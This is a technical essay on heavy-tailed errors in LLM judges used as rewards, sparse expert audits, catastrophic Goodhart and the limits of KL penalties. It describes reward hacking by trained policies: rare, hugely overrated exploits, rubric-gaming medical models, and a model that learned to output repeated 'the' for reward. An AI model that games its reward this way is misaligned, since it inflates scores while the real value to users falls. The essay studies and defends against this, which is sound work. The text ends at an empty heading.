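# Heavy-tailed judge errors and the limits of sparse expert correction

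## A cheap judge, a rare expert check, and errors that overrate

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by scoring its answers. The policy produces several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more probable. For a mathematics problem, the reward can come from comparing the final answer with a known solution. Medical advice and legal memos have no answer key, so developers often use a second language model as the judge. The judge usually uses a rubric, a checklist of criteria for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained medical and scientific models this way in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, with rewards between 0 and 1.

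Such a judge is cheap enough to score every answer, but it makes mistakes. A physician or a lawyer would make fewer but cannot read everything. One compromise is to score every answer with the judge, send a small random sample to an expert, and use the expert's verdicts to correct the judge's scores. The protection this gives is hard to quantify when the judge is usually about right but occasionally overrates an answer by a wide margin.

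The expert can check only a small share of the answers because training produces so many. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek scored them with fixed rules, so this run needed no judge. The training algorithm, GRPO, calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of its group of 16 from its own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable. The training objective also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts away from a reference model, typically the one that training started from.

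Expert checks take far more time and money. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, graders took over an hour per comparison. At an hour each, 5.3 million answers would take one person about 2,700 working years. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians needed about 18 minutes, or $29.50, to write a scoring rubric for a single case, which a language model did for two cents. If an expert check cost as much as a clinician's rubric, checking one answer in a thousand over a run of R1-Zero's length would cost about $157,000. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of the R1-Zero run at $202,000.

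### Random checks as measurement and as reward

Auditors have long used random checks for measurement. If an evaluator fixes in advance the probability that each output goes to the expert, then weighting each expert verdict by one over that probability gives an unbiased estimate of the average verdict over all outputs, including the unchecked ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this design as the default for measuring judged agents whenever there is money for human labels. The estimate is valid because the evaluator controls the random draw, and it remains valid even if the statistical model that fills in the missing labels is wrong.

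The same weighting can go into the reward. When the expert finds that the judge overrated an output, the training code divides the error by the check probability and subtracts the result from the reward, so that on average the corrections also make up for the errors nobody checked. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, treat random checks with this kind of correction as one of the natural defaults for allocating a limited number of strong checks during training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, instead give a checked output its true score, minus a penalty if the judge overrated it by more than a set tolerance.

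Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer cannot, in general, replace the expert by looking for trouble in the training logs. Suppose two worlds have the same judge, but every output it accepts is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the judge's verdicts, so it runs identically in both worlds and produces logs with the same distribution. Any alarm based on those logs therefore goes off equally often in both. The missing information has to come from outside the logs, and Moya and colleagues get it from audits that reveal whether an accepted output is correct.

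The idea of learning from a few properly evaluated attempts dates from about 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) drew on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of its co-authors, to describe semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. As a first experiment, the paper proposed showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes and checking whether the agent learns nearly as fast as when it sees every reward. It also suggested combining a few calls to the true objective with frequent calls to an imperfect proxy, which is essentially the scheme described above. The hope was that a cleaning robot trained this way would have no reason to hide a mess under the rug, since hiding it would only make what the user sees a worse guide to the reward that counts. Whether the proxy helps depends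 on how it relates to the true objective. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* gives sufficient conditions under which plentiful proxy feedback provably reduces the amount of expert data needed, with medicine, education and law as the intended uses.

### Four symbols

U is the judge's score for an output, and V is the output's true value by the standard the developer cares about. The overrating error is X = U − V, so a positive X means the judge scored the output too high. The check rate p is the probability that a given output goes to the expert.

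An expert check is assumed to reveal V, which is an idealisation. In GDPval, experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with the experts on 66%. These rates are close, but they measure only how often graders differ, not by how much, so they are a poor measure of the rare, large errors at issue here.

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish misreadings, where the judge credits a criterion that stronger judges reject, from omissions, where the rubric leaves out something that matters. Both push the score above the true value, so X includes both. An expert who only reapplies the same rubric would catch the misreadings but miss the omissions, which is a reason to ask experts to judge the answer as a whole.

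### Why overrating does the harm

A judge that overrates everything by the same amount does no harm in GRPO, because subtracting the group average removes the constant. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's error into bias and noise, and uses "reward hacking" to mean that optimisation pressure builds up on the bias. The policy can learn to take advantage of an error that recurs with a certain type of output, but not of noise that changes randomly each time the judge reads an output. An exploit is an output, or type of output, that the judge overrates by a large amount.

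Errors in the other direction are much less dangerous. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why in a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. In its simplest case, the quantity that sets an output's probability grows at a rate equal to

(current probability of the output) × (its reward − the policy's current average reward).

An output that scores below average therefore loses probability, whether or not the score is accurate. If the judge underrates a good answer, the policy finds others, so the mistake usually does little harm unless that answer was the best available. Underrating can even help, because the policy can stay near a mediocre but probable output for a very long time, and a low score moves it away. An overrated output gains probability, so the policy produces it more often and the first factor in the product grows.

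That first factor also makes errors on improbable outputs nearly harmless at the start of training, as Shang and colleagues prove with a bound. The bound weakens as the error grows and as training continues. Their rewards also lie between −1 and 1, so no error in their model can exceed 2. Without such a limit, a large enough error can make up for an output's low probability. For example, an output with probability 1 in 10,000 that scores 100 above average gets the same push as an output with probability 1 in 100 that scores 1 above average.

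Real judges also err more often on the generous side. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five candidate judges with a panel of three frontier models, and all five wrongly credited criteria more often than they wrongly refused them, in both medicine and science. For GPT-4o-mini on science questions, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. Those figures describe answers from the base policy, the model before reinforcement learning. During training against GPT-4o-mini in medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A judge's error rate on the base policy can therefore greatly understate its errors on the trained policy.

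### Light and heavy tails

How often a judge errs doesn't determine how large its largest errors are. The tail of the error distribution is the probability P(X > t) that the error X exceeds a threshold t, for large t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which X is heavy-tailed if e^(st) · P(X > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive s. This means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise X is light-tailed. Four textbook distributions illustrate the difference.

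| Distribution of X | P(X > 3) | P(X > 10) | P(X > 30) | P(X > 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.0013 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁸ | about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ |
| Exponential, tail e^(−t) | 0.050 | 0.000045 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Stretched exponential, tail e^(−√t) | 0.18 | 0.042 | 0.0042 | 0.000045 |
| Pareto, tail 1/t² (for t ≥ 1) | 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |

The normal and the exponential are light-tailed. Under either of them, an error above 100 will not happen in any affordable training run. Under the Pareto distribution, it happens once in 10,000 outputs, or about 530 times in 5.3 million. The stretched exponential is also heavy-tailed, and up to a threshold of about 74 it makes large errors more likely than this Pareto does. Past that threshold it makes them less likely, and the probability of an error above 1,000 is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, compared with one in a million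 under the Pareto. Both have a mean of 2, but the stretched exponential has a variance of 20 and the Pareto has infinite variance, so the average of a sample of errors converges much more slowly under the Pareto.

Whether the judge's errors are heavy-tailed matters for training. Kwa and colleagues proved that when they are, some policies reach arbitrarily high judge scores with almost no KL divergence from the base policy and no more true value than it has. They named this catastrophic Goodhart.

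Real judges score on a bounded scale, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, so their errors are also bounded and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this and call a distribution "effectively" heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. What counts as large depends on how much ordinary answers differ. If they differ by about a point on a scale that runs to 100, there is room for every column of the table. If they differ by several tenths on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst possible error is only a few times an ordinary difference, which leaves little room for a heavy tail. The programming task in Li and colleagues' experiments is an extreme case, in which a solution that games the tests receives 3.5 but deserves 0.5. Every such error is exactly 3, so these errors can become more frequent but not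 larger.

### A score that rises alone, and a true value that falls

If a base policy has probability 1/t² of producing an exploit that the judge overrates by t, and training raises this probability to 1/t, then at t = 100 exploits go from one output in 10,000 to one in 100. Their contribution to the average judge score rises from 0.01 to 1. If an exploit is really worth as much as an ordinary output, the average true value has not changed, and the whole gain of 0.99 is error.

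Now suppose each exploit is worth 10 points less than an ordinary output. True value falls by only about 0.1, because 99 outputs in 100 are unchanged. Rare and enormous errors mostly inflate the score. True value falls a long way only if the policy changes how it answers a large share of prompts, and moderate errors that raise the score on nearly every prompt are enough to cause that.

Experiments have produced both outcomes. Wang and colleagues found the milder one when they trained small open models against learned reward models and used two stronger reward models to measure true value. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in score reflected no gain in true value, which levelled off and fell at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. A flat average can still hide a collapse on some type of prompt. One policy correctly answered 35% of a set of neutral factual questions before reinforcement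 learning and 2% afterwards, because it had learned to explain how to look things up instead.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical rubrics raised a small model's average rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its average score on criteria that practising physicians had written, and that were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The rubric added up points, so a long list of easy advice could make up for missing the one decision that mattered. DeepSeek had a similar problem with its learned reward model for helpfulness. The reward rose while performance on programming contests declined, and the company confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026)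 points out that a judge that is only lenient cannot produce this pattern, because a fixed bias shifts the whole score curve without changing its direction.

Moya and colleagues give the exact condition under which correctness falls for a pass-or-fail judge that never rejects a correct output. The loss from a higher error rate among accepted outputs must outweigh the gain from accepting more outputs. Suppose the judge at first accepts 50% of outputs, and 10% of those are wrong. Later it accepts 60%, and 30% of those are wrong. The reward rises by ten points, but the share of all outputs that are correct falls from 45% to 42%.

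A developer who sees only U cannot tell these cases apart from real progress, and the expert checks few outputs. At a check rate of one in a thousand, a run of 5.3 million outputs gets n = 5,300 checks. If the policy stayed at the example's base rate of exploits, the run would contain about 530 exploits, and the expert would see about 0.5 of them on average. At the trained policy's rate, the run would contain about 53,000, and the expert would see about 53. What can n expert checks guarantee against a score that rises only because of error, and against a fall in true value?

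## Finding out what a penalty on drift does not cover

The usual protection against errors in a reward is the KL penalty, which discourages a policy from drifting away from the base policy. If the judge is accurate on the kind of answer the base policy gives, it should also score the answers of a nearby policy correctly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call a preset limit on this drift the "consensus recipe" against overoptimisation. A developer deciding how many expert checks to buy needs to know which errors the penalty already covers, and Kwa and colleagues proved that it does not cover heavy-tailed ones.

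For a trained policy P and a base policy Q, the KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Each output contributes the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability, weighted by how often the trained policy produces it. Because of this weighting, a policy can make an output a thousand times more probable at almost no cost, provided that the output is still rare afterwards.

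Training with a KL penalty maximises

(average of U) − β · D(P‖Q),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Some developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target value.

### What an exploit costs in drift

The previous section's exploit, which the judge overrates by t and whose probability training raises from 1/t² to 1/t, will serve as a running example. All other outputs keep their relative frequencies. The sum then has only two terms:

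D = (1/t) · ln t + (1 − 1/t) · ln( (1 − 1/t) / (1 − 1/t²) ).

For large t this is roughly (ln t − 1)/t. The average judge score rises by t · (1/t − 1/t²) = 1 − 1/t.

| Overrating t | Base probability | Trained probability | Rise in average score | KL cost (nats) | β that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 0.144 | 6 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.036 | 27 |
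| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.0059 | 169 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0008 | 1,218 |

The gain hardly changes from row to row, while the penalty falls by a factor of about 176, so no single β is large enough for every t. A very large β would also stop the policy from learning anything useful. If true value were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the judge made no errors, the best policy at β = 169 would improve true value by only 1/169, or about 0.006.

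This trick can also achieve a gain larger than 1. If the trained policy produces the exploit with probability c/t instead of 1/t, the gain is about c. With c = 100 and t = 1,000,000, the average score rises by 100 while the policy drifts by 0.0017 nats.

### Why this works for every heavy tail

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues generalises the example. Let Q be any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Then for any target M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from Q is below ε.

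The proof constructs P. Shift the scale so that Q has mean zero, and let F(t) be the probability under Q of a value above t. Pick a number c larger than M, and a threshold t larger than c. Multiply all probabilities above t by c/(tF(t)), so that they add up to c/t, and shrink all the others by a common factor so that the total is still 1.

This moves an amount of probability c/t − F(t) from below the threshold to above it. The average value above the threshold is more than t. The average value below it is negative, because the two parts must average out to zero. The mean therefore rises by more than

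t · (c/t − F(t)) = c − t · F(t).

Because Q has a finite mean, t · F(t) goes to zero as t increases, so in the limit the mean rises by at least c.

For the cost, note that P(x)/Q(x) takes only two values, one on each side of the threshold. So

D = (c/t) · ln( (c/t) / F(t) ) + (1 − c/t) · ln( (1 − c/t) / (1 − F(t)) ).

The second term goes to zero, because 1 − c/t and 1 − F(t) both go to 1. The first term is less than (c/t) · ln(1/F(t)), because c/t is less than 1. By the definition of a heavy tail, for every s > 0, F(t) is larger than e^(−st) once t is large enough. Then ln(1/F(t)) is less than st, and the first term is less than (c/t) · st = cs. Since s can be arbitrarily small, the first term also goes to zero, and so does the penalty.

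For lighter tails, where F(t) falls like e^(−t^θ), the same calculation gives ln(1/F(t)) = t^θ and a required divergence of about c · t^(θ−1). This goes to zero if θ is below 1, approaches c if θ equals 1, and grows without limit if θ is above 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, grade tails by this exponent and propose a different divergence for the heavy ones. The stretched exponential distribution from the previous section has θ = 1/2, and a Pareto tail is heavier than any tail of this form. For the four distributions compared in that section, raising P(X > t) to 1/t requires the following divergence, in nats.

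| Distribution of X | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5.0 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Exponential, tail e^(−t) | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Stretched exponential, tail e^(−√t) | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0090 |
| Pareto, tail 1/t² | 0.144 | 0.036 | 0.0059 | 0.0008 |

The KL divergences for the Pareto errors equal those in the running example, because KL divergence depends only on how much probability lies above the threshold. But the gain is about twice as large, since a Pareto error above t averages 2t. For the stretched exponential, the KL divergence rises at first, and the theorem shows only that it eventually falls. A judge's scale is bounded, so the errors may never get large enough for that fall to occur. The developer therefore has to check the KL divergence over the range of errors the judge can make.

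### From scores to text

Theorem 1 is about a distribution of numbers, but a language model produces text one token at a time. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, provided that each token the model picks is just appended to the text so far and that the score depends only on the finished text.

The construction multiplies the base policy's probability for each complete text by a factor that depends only on the text's score, chosen as in Theorem 1. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the two distributions of texts equals the divergence between the two distributions of scores. To turn the result into a language model, we set the probability of each next token to the share of texts with the current beginning that continue with that token under the new distribution. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives its new probability.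 The divergence over whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, so a penalty calculated as an average per token is no larger than that sum.

The theorem therefore covers a model that writes an answer and receives a score, but not an agent whose tools or users respond unpredictably, because that agent's choices do not determine the final state.

The result is about the judge score U. If U is heavy-tailed under the base policy while the true value V is light-tailed, the heavy tail must come from the error X.

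### What the penalty does cover

Theorem 2 completes the proof of catastrophic Goodhart by showing that the average true value can barely move when the KL divergence is close to zero. If a quantity is light-tailed under the base policy, a limit on the KL divergence also limits its average, which approaches its value under the base policy as the divergence goes to zero. The way to raise the average with the least KL divergence is to multiply each probability by e^(x/λ), where x is the quantity's value and λ is a constant, and then rescale. With a light tail, the resulting average is finite when λ is large enough.

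Aouad and colleagues bound the gain in true reward for a policy that picks among responses whose true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If the divergence is at most K, the gain is at most K/s + sσ²/2 for every s > 0. The best choice of s gives the bound σ√(2K), and the same argument works for any normally distributed V. At the 0.0059 nats in the third row of the running example, true value can rise by at most 0.11σ and, because the normal distribution is symmetric, fall by at most the same amount.

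A small divergence therefore limits the damage to true value even when the judge score has risen a lot. This protection weakens as the policy drifts. Picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a divergence of about 10 nats, where the bound is 4.5σ in either direction. The protection also requires the harm from bad outputs to be light-tailed. If some outputs do enormous harm, so that −V is heavy-tailed, then Theorem 1 applies to −V, and there are policies very close to the base policy with an arbitrarily low average true value.

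Theorem 4 describes what happens when the developer relaxes the penalty by lowering β. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each output's base probability by e^(U/β) and rescales. If X and V are independent, this factor splits into e^(X/β) and e^(V/β), and only the second affects the distribution of V. With light tails and no upper limit on V, the average true value then grows without limit as β goes to zero. An exponential tail is a borderline case that counts as light, but the argument fails for it. With the tail e^(−t), each extra point of score adds only about one nat of drift, so the penalised objective has no maximum once β is below 1.

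Theorems 5 and 6 replace the penalty with a simpler model of optimisation, in which the policy produces only outputs that score at least t. Theorem 5 assumes that X and V are independent, that X is subexponential (a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed), and that the tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Under these assumptions, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to the average over all outputs as t increases. An enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error on an ordinary output, because the tail of X is so flat that a somewhat better output is hardly more likely to reach the threshold. Theorem 6 instead assumes that the tail of X falls so steeply that each extra point of V makes an output much more likely to reach the threshold. The average true value of the selected outputs then grows without limit as t increases, provided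 V has no upper limit.

Suppose the true value V is normal with standard deviation 1. If the judge's error X has the Pareto tail 1/t², outputs that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.02. If X is also normal with standard deviation 1, the average is about 50.

Kwa and colleagues simulated this by drawing N pairs of X and V, keeping the pair with the highest sum, and increasing N from 1 to 65,536. When X had a finite standard deviation, they gave V twice that standard deviation, so that most of the variation in ordinary samples came from true value. With normal errors, the selected V kept rising. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose at first, but in five of six combinations it began to decline at around N = 100 to 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never improved V noticeably. Picking the best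 of N produces a drift of ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The decline therefore began after considerable drift, whereas the policies of Theorem 1 need almost none.

### Whether training finds these policies

Theorems 1 and 3 show that certain policies exist, but they don't show that training ends up at one. Kwa and colleagues state that these policies are just one family among many with high scores. They think training is more likely to keep increasing both the score and the divergence.

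The running example supports them. With β = 10 and an exploit overrated by 100, a policy that produces the exploit once in 100 outputs scores 0.63 above the base policy on the penalised objective. The best policy produces it in 69% of outputs and scores 11.6 above the base policy. If the exploit is overrated by 1,000, the best policy produces almost nothing else, and its divergence is 13.8 nats. Once an optimiser has found the exploit, producing it often therefore scores higher than keeping it rare. The effect on true value then depends on the exploit's true value, and Theorem 2 gives little protection this far from the base policy.

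The optimiser also has to find the exploit, and reinforcement learning learns from outputs that the policy produces. At the base rate, the run of 5.3 million outputs that contains about 530 exploits overrated by 100 would contain only about five overrated by 1,000, and would have about a 5% chance of containing even one overrated by 10,000. In the proof, the exploit does best as t goes to infinity, but that is where training is least likely to find it. In practice, exploits that are large but not extremely rare look more dangerous.

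However, small exploits can lead to larger ones. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, on a reward that they had deliberately made heavy-tailed. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and added an error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5 and did not cap the reward. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later, its completions consisted largely of "the", and the reward passed one billion. Each additional "the" earned more reward, so the policy could reach extreme outputs gradually instead of having to find one by chance. This shows that training can reach heavy-tailed errors despite a KL target, at least when a developer plants them where small steps toward them increase the reward. Whether judges have heavy-tailed errors of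 their own has to be measured, and the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues also describe cases where they do expect a high score without real gains. One is an objective that flattens out as the average score rises, such as a sigmoid of the average score, minus the KL divergence. Once the score is high enough, the only improvement left is to reduce the divergence, which takes true value back to its base level. Another is a fixed limit on the divergence. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it produces exploits and how severe they are. At the limit, it can still raise its score by making exploits more severe, but it has to offset the extra divergence by producing fewer of them or giving up quality. When exploits already account for most of the average score, giving up quality lowers the score less.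 This second argument is informal, and they present its conclusion as likely, not proven.

### When the error depends on the true value

Theorems 4, 5 and 6 all assume that the error is independent of the true value. If that holds, selecting for a high judge score cannot make true value worse than average, however heavy the tail. A better output needs less upward error to reach any given score, so selection favours better outputs at least slightly.

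Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors are probably not independent, and they show in a footnote that a natural weaker assumption is not enough. Let the true value V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When V is between −1 and 1, let the judge's error X be normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise let X be 0. The judge's errors are light-tailed and unbiased at every level of quality, but they occur only on ordinary outputs, and very good and very bad outputs are scored exactly. A score above 10 can come from an output worth more than 10, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³, or from an ordinary output with a lucky error, which is at least 10¹⁶ times more likely. The highest scores therefore go to ordinary outputs, and true value never rises above about 1. The footnote gives the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the better ordinary outputs need less luck, but true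 value stops improving either way.

Dependence also helps to explain an apparent conflict with earlier experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true value, and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate its preferences. Optimising a policy against one of these imitations first raised true value and then lowered it. For reinforcement learning, the curve d · (a − b · ln d) fitted true value well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At a given divergence, it raised the judge score but did not improve true value.

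Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors cannot produce this fall. With such errors, true value should keep rising by a fixed fraction of a point for each extra point of judge score. They attribute the fall mainly to the reward model failing on outputs unlike its training data. For instance, it may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

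Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the other direction. Since open reward models look light-tailed, and light tails with independence rule out overoptimisation, they infer that error and true value are not independent, and that text with a large error also tends to have low true value. Alternatively, they say, a stronger search might uncover heavy tails in the open models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors. The fitted curve counts somewhat against both alternatives, because it eventually drops below the base policy's level, and independent errors cannot push true value that low, whatever their tails. However, the curve's constants come from a limited range of divergences, so its far end is an extrapolation.

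El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) later sorted these outcomes into types in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, using the correlation between judge score and true value among the top-scoring outputs. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They called it "weak" if this correlation goes to zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and "strong" if the correlation becomes negative, so that further optimisation is harmful. Assuming errors are independent of true value, they found the strong form when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than true value. As a rule of thumb for such errors, selecting the top 1% of outputs is safe only if score and value have a correlation of about 0.99995 over all outputs.

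Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence, added a "benign" form, and defined each form by what eventually happens to true value.

| Type | What happens as the score threshold rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays informative, and true value approaches its maximum | Independent errors with a lighter tail than a heavy-tailed true value |
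| Benign | The correlation among top scores goes to zero, but true value still approaches its maximum | True value and error both normal, with more variance in true value |
| Weak | True value stays below some level short of its maximum | Independent heavy-tailed errors, light-tailed true value |
| Strong | True value falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that are larger on worse outputs |

The meaning of "strong" has therefore changed. With independent power-law errors, true value rises to a peak, then declines towards its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong because optimising past the peak does harm, but it is weak by the 2025 definition because the policy ends up no worse than it started.

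Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out two cases. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with covariance c. Among outputs that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is about

m · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

They assume that V has the larger variance, which guarantees that this ratio is positive. Without that assumption, it is negative whenever c is below −Var(V). For example, if V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and the covariance is −1.5, true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of judge score. A developer could notice this before training. The numerator is the covariance between V and U, so in this example the judge score would already be negatively correlated with true value, at about −0.35, among the base policy's outputs. A hundred expert checks would very probably reveal it.

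In the second case, V is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and X has a Pareto tail but tends to be larger when V is small. With a tail of 1/x², outputs with an error above 100 have an average true value of 0.0001, compared with 1 for all outputs. As the error threshold rises, the average true value of the outputs above it falls towards zero, the minimum. A lighter tail makes this worse. With a tail of 1/x³, the average for errors above 100 is 0.000001, because only an even worse output can produce an error of that size. The harm from optimisation therefore depends on which outputs have the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

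Whether optimisation is harmful or merely useless thus depends on the true value of the outputs with the largest errors. Average true value ends up near its original level if those outputs are about as good as the others, and lower if they are worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme example in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst outputs. Selecting for high scores then drives average true value to minus infinity.

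The KL penalty still keeps the loss of true value small in these cases, but it does not prevent the inflated score. In the second case of Majka and El-Mhamdi, a policy that produces only outputs scoring above 100 has drifted by about 9 nats and lost almost all of its true value. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a hundred, as in the running example, has drifted by 0.036 nats and lost about 1%.

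Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a developer cannot know in advance which type applies. They reason that nobody can write down the true goal as a formula, so a developer cannot know the tail of the error either, and they regard the strong form as a plausible default. They acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. They also take the relative thickness of the two tails to be the main factor, which fits poorly with an example in which a lighter tail does more harm. Their argument leaves out evidence that needs no formula. An expert who determines V for one output also determines X = U − V for that output, so a random sample of expert checks is a sample from the joint distribution of error and true value. How much a developer can learn about the tail from such a sample depends on how many of the rare, large errors it contains.

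## Measuring the tail of the judge's errors

Sending n random outputs to an expert gives a developer n values of the error X = U − V. If the judge's error exceeds a given size with probability q, about nq of these values will exceed it. With 5,300 checks and the Pareto tail 1/t², about 53 errors will be above 10, six above 30 and one above 73. The chance of seeing any error above 100 is 41%, and the chance of seeing any above 1,000 is 0.5%. The sample shows the tail down to a frequency of about one in n and gives almost no information about rarer errors.

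Seeing no error above some size is also weak evidence. If n checks find none, the developer can be 95% confident only that the frequency of such errors is below about 3/n, which for 5,300 checks is 1 in 1,770. At that frequency, outputs overrated by 10,000 points would add 5.7 points to the average score. To estimate how often errors larger than those observed occur, the standard tools estimate the tail's shape from the observed errors and assume that it stays the same for larger ones.

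### Plots, the Hill estimator and a fit above a threshold

A quantile plot plots each observed error against the matching quantile of a reference distribution. The exponential is a good reference because it lies on the border between light and heavy tails. If the points form a straight line, the tail looks exponential. If the line bends upwards at the right, the largest errors are larger than an exponential would produce, which suggests a heavy tail. A downward bend suggests a light tail.

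A plot of the logarithm of P(X > t) against t contains the same information. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a normal tail falls more and more steeply, and a heavy tail flattens out. If the logarithm is plotted against ln t instead, a Pareto tail becomes a straight line whose slope is minus its exponent. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, recommend this plot for the scores of incorrect answers. Incorrect answers all have the same true value on a pass-or-fail standard, so their scores differ only because of error. The expert then only has to say whether each answer is right.

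The Hill estimator turns the plot into a number. Sort the errors from largest to smallest, pick a number k, and average the logarithms of how far the k largest exceed the next one:

H(k) = (1/k) · Σ ln( X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎ ), for i = 1 to k.

For a tail that falls like 1/t^α, H(k) estimates 1/α, so the Pareto tail 1/t² gives 0.5. A value of 0.5 or more means infinite variance, and a value of 1 or more means that even the average error is infinite. However, H(k) is positive for light tails as well, so a single reading proves little. These are the approximate readings to expect from 5,300 checks:

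| Distribution of X | k = 500 | k = 50 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Exponential, tail e^(−t) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Stretched exponential, tail e^(−√t) | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Pareto, tail 1/t² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the Pareto row stays level. In the other rows, the estimate falls as k shrinks and it moves further into the tail. At k = 500, the stretched exponential looks heavier than the Pareto. At k = 5 the rows differ clearly, but the typical error is roughly the estimate divided by √k, so a true 0.50 typically comes out between about 0.3 and 0.7. With 5,300 checks, a developer can distinguish a Pareto tail from a normal one, but not reliably from a stretched exponential.

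For the third method, the developer picks a high threshold, such as the value that 5% of errors exceed, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which errors exceed it. The fit yields a shape parameter ξ. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with exponent 1/ξ, and a negative ξ means the tail ends at some maximum. Exponential tails have ξ = 0, but so do stretched exponential and lognormal tails, which are both heavy-tailed by the definition in Kwa's theorem. A fit with ξ near 0 therefore does not show that a KL penalty is safe.

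The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of errors above the threshold. With 5,300 checks, the top 5% contains 265 errors, which gives a standard error of 0.09 if the true ξ is 0.5. The top 1% contains only 53 errors, and the 95% interval then runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Small samples and bounded scales

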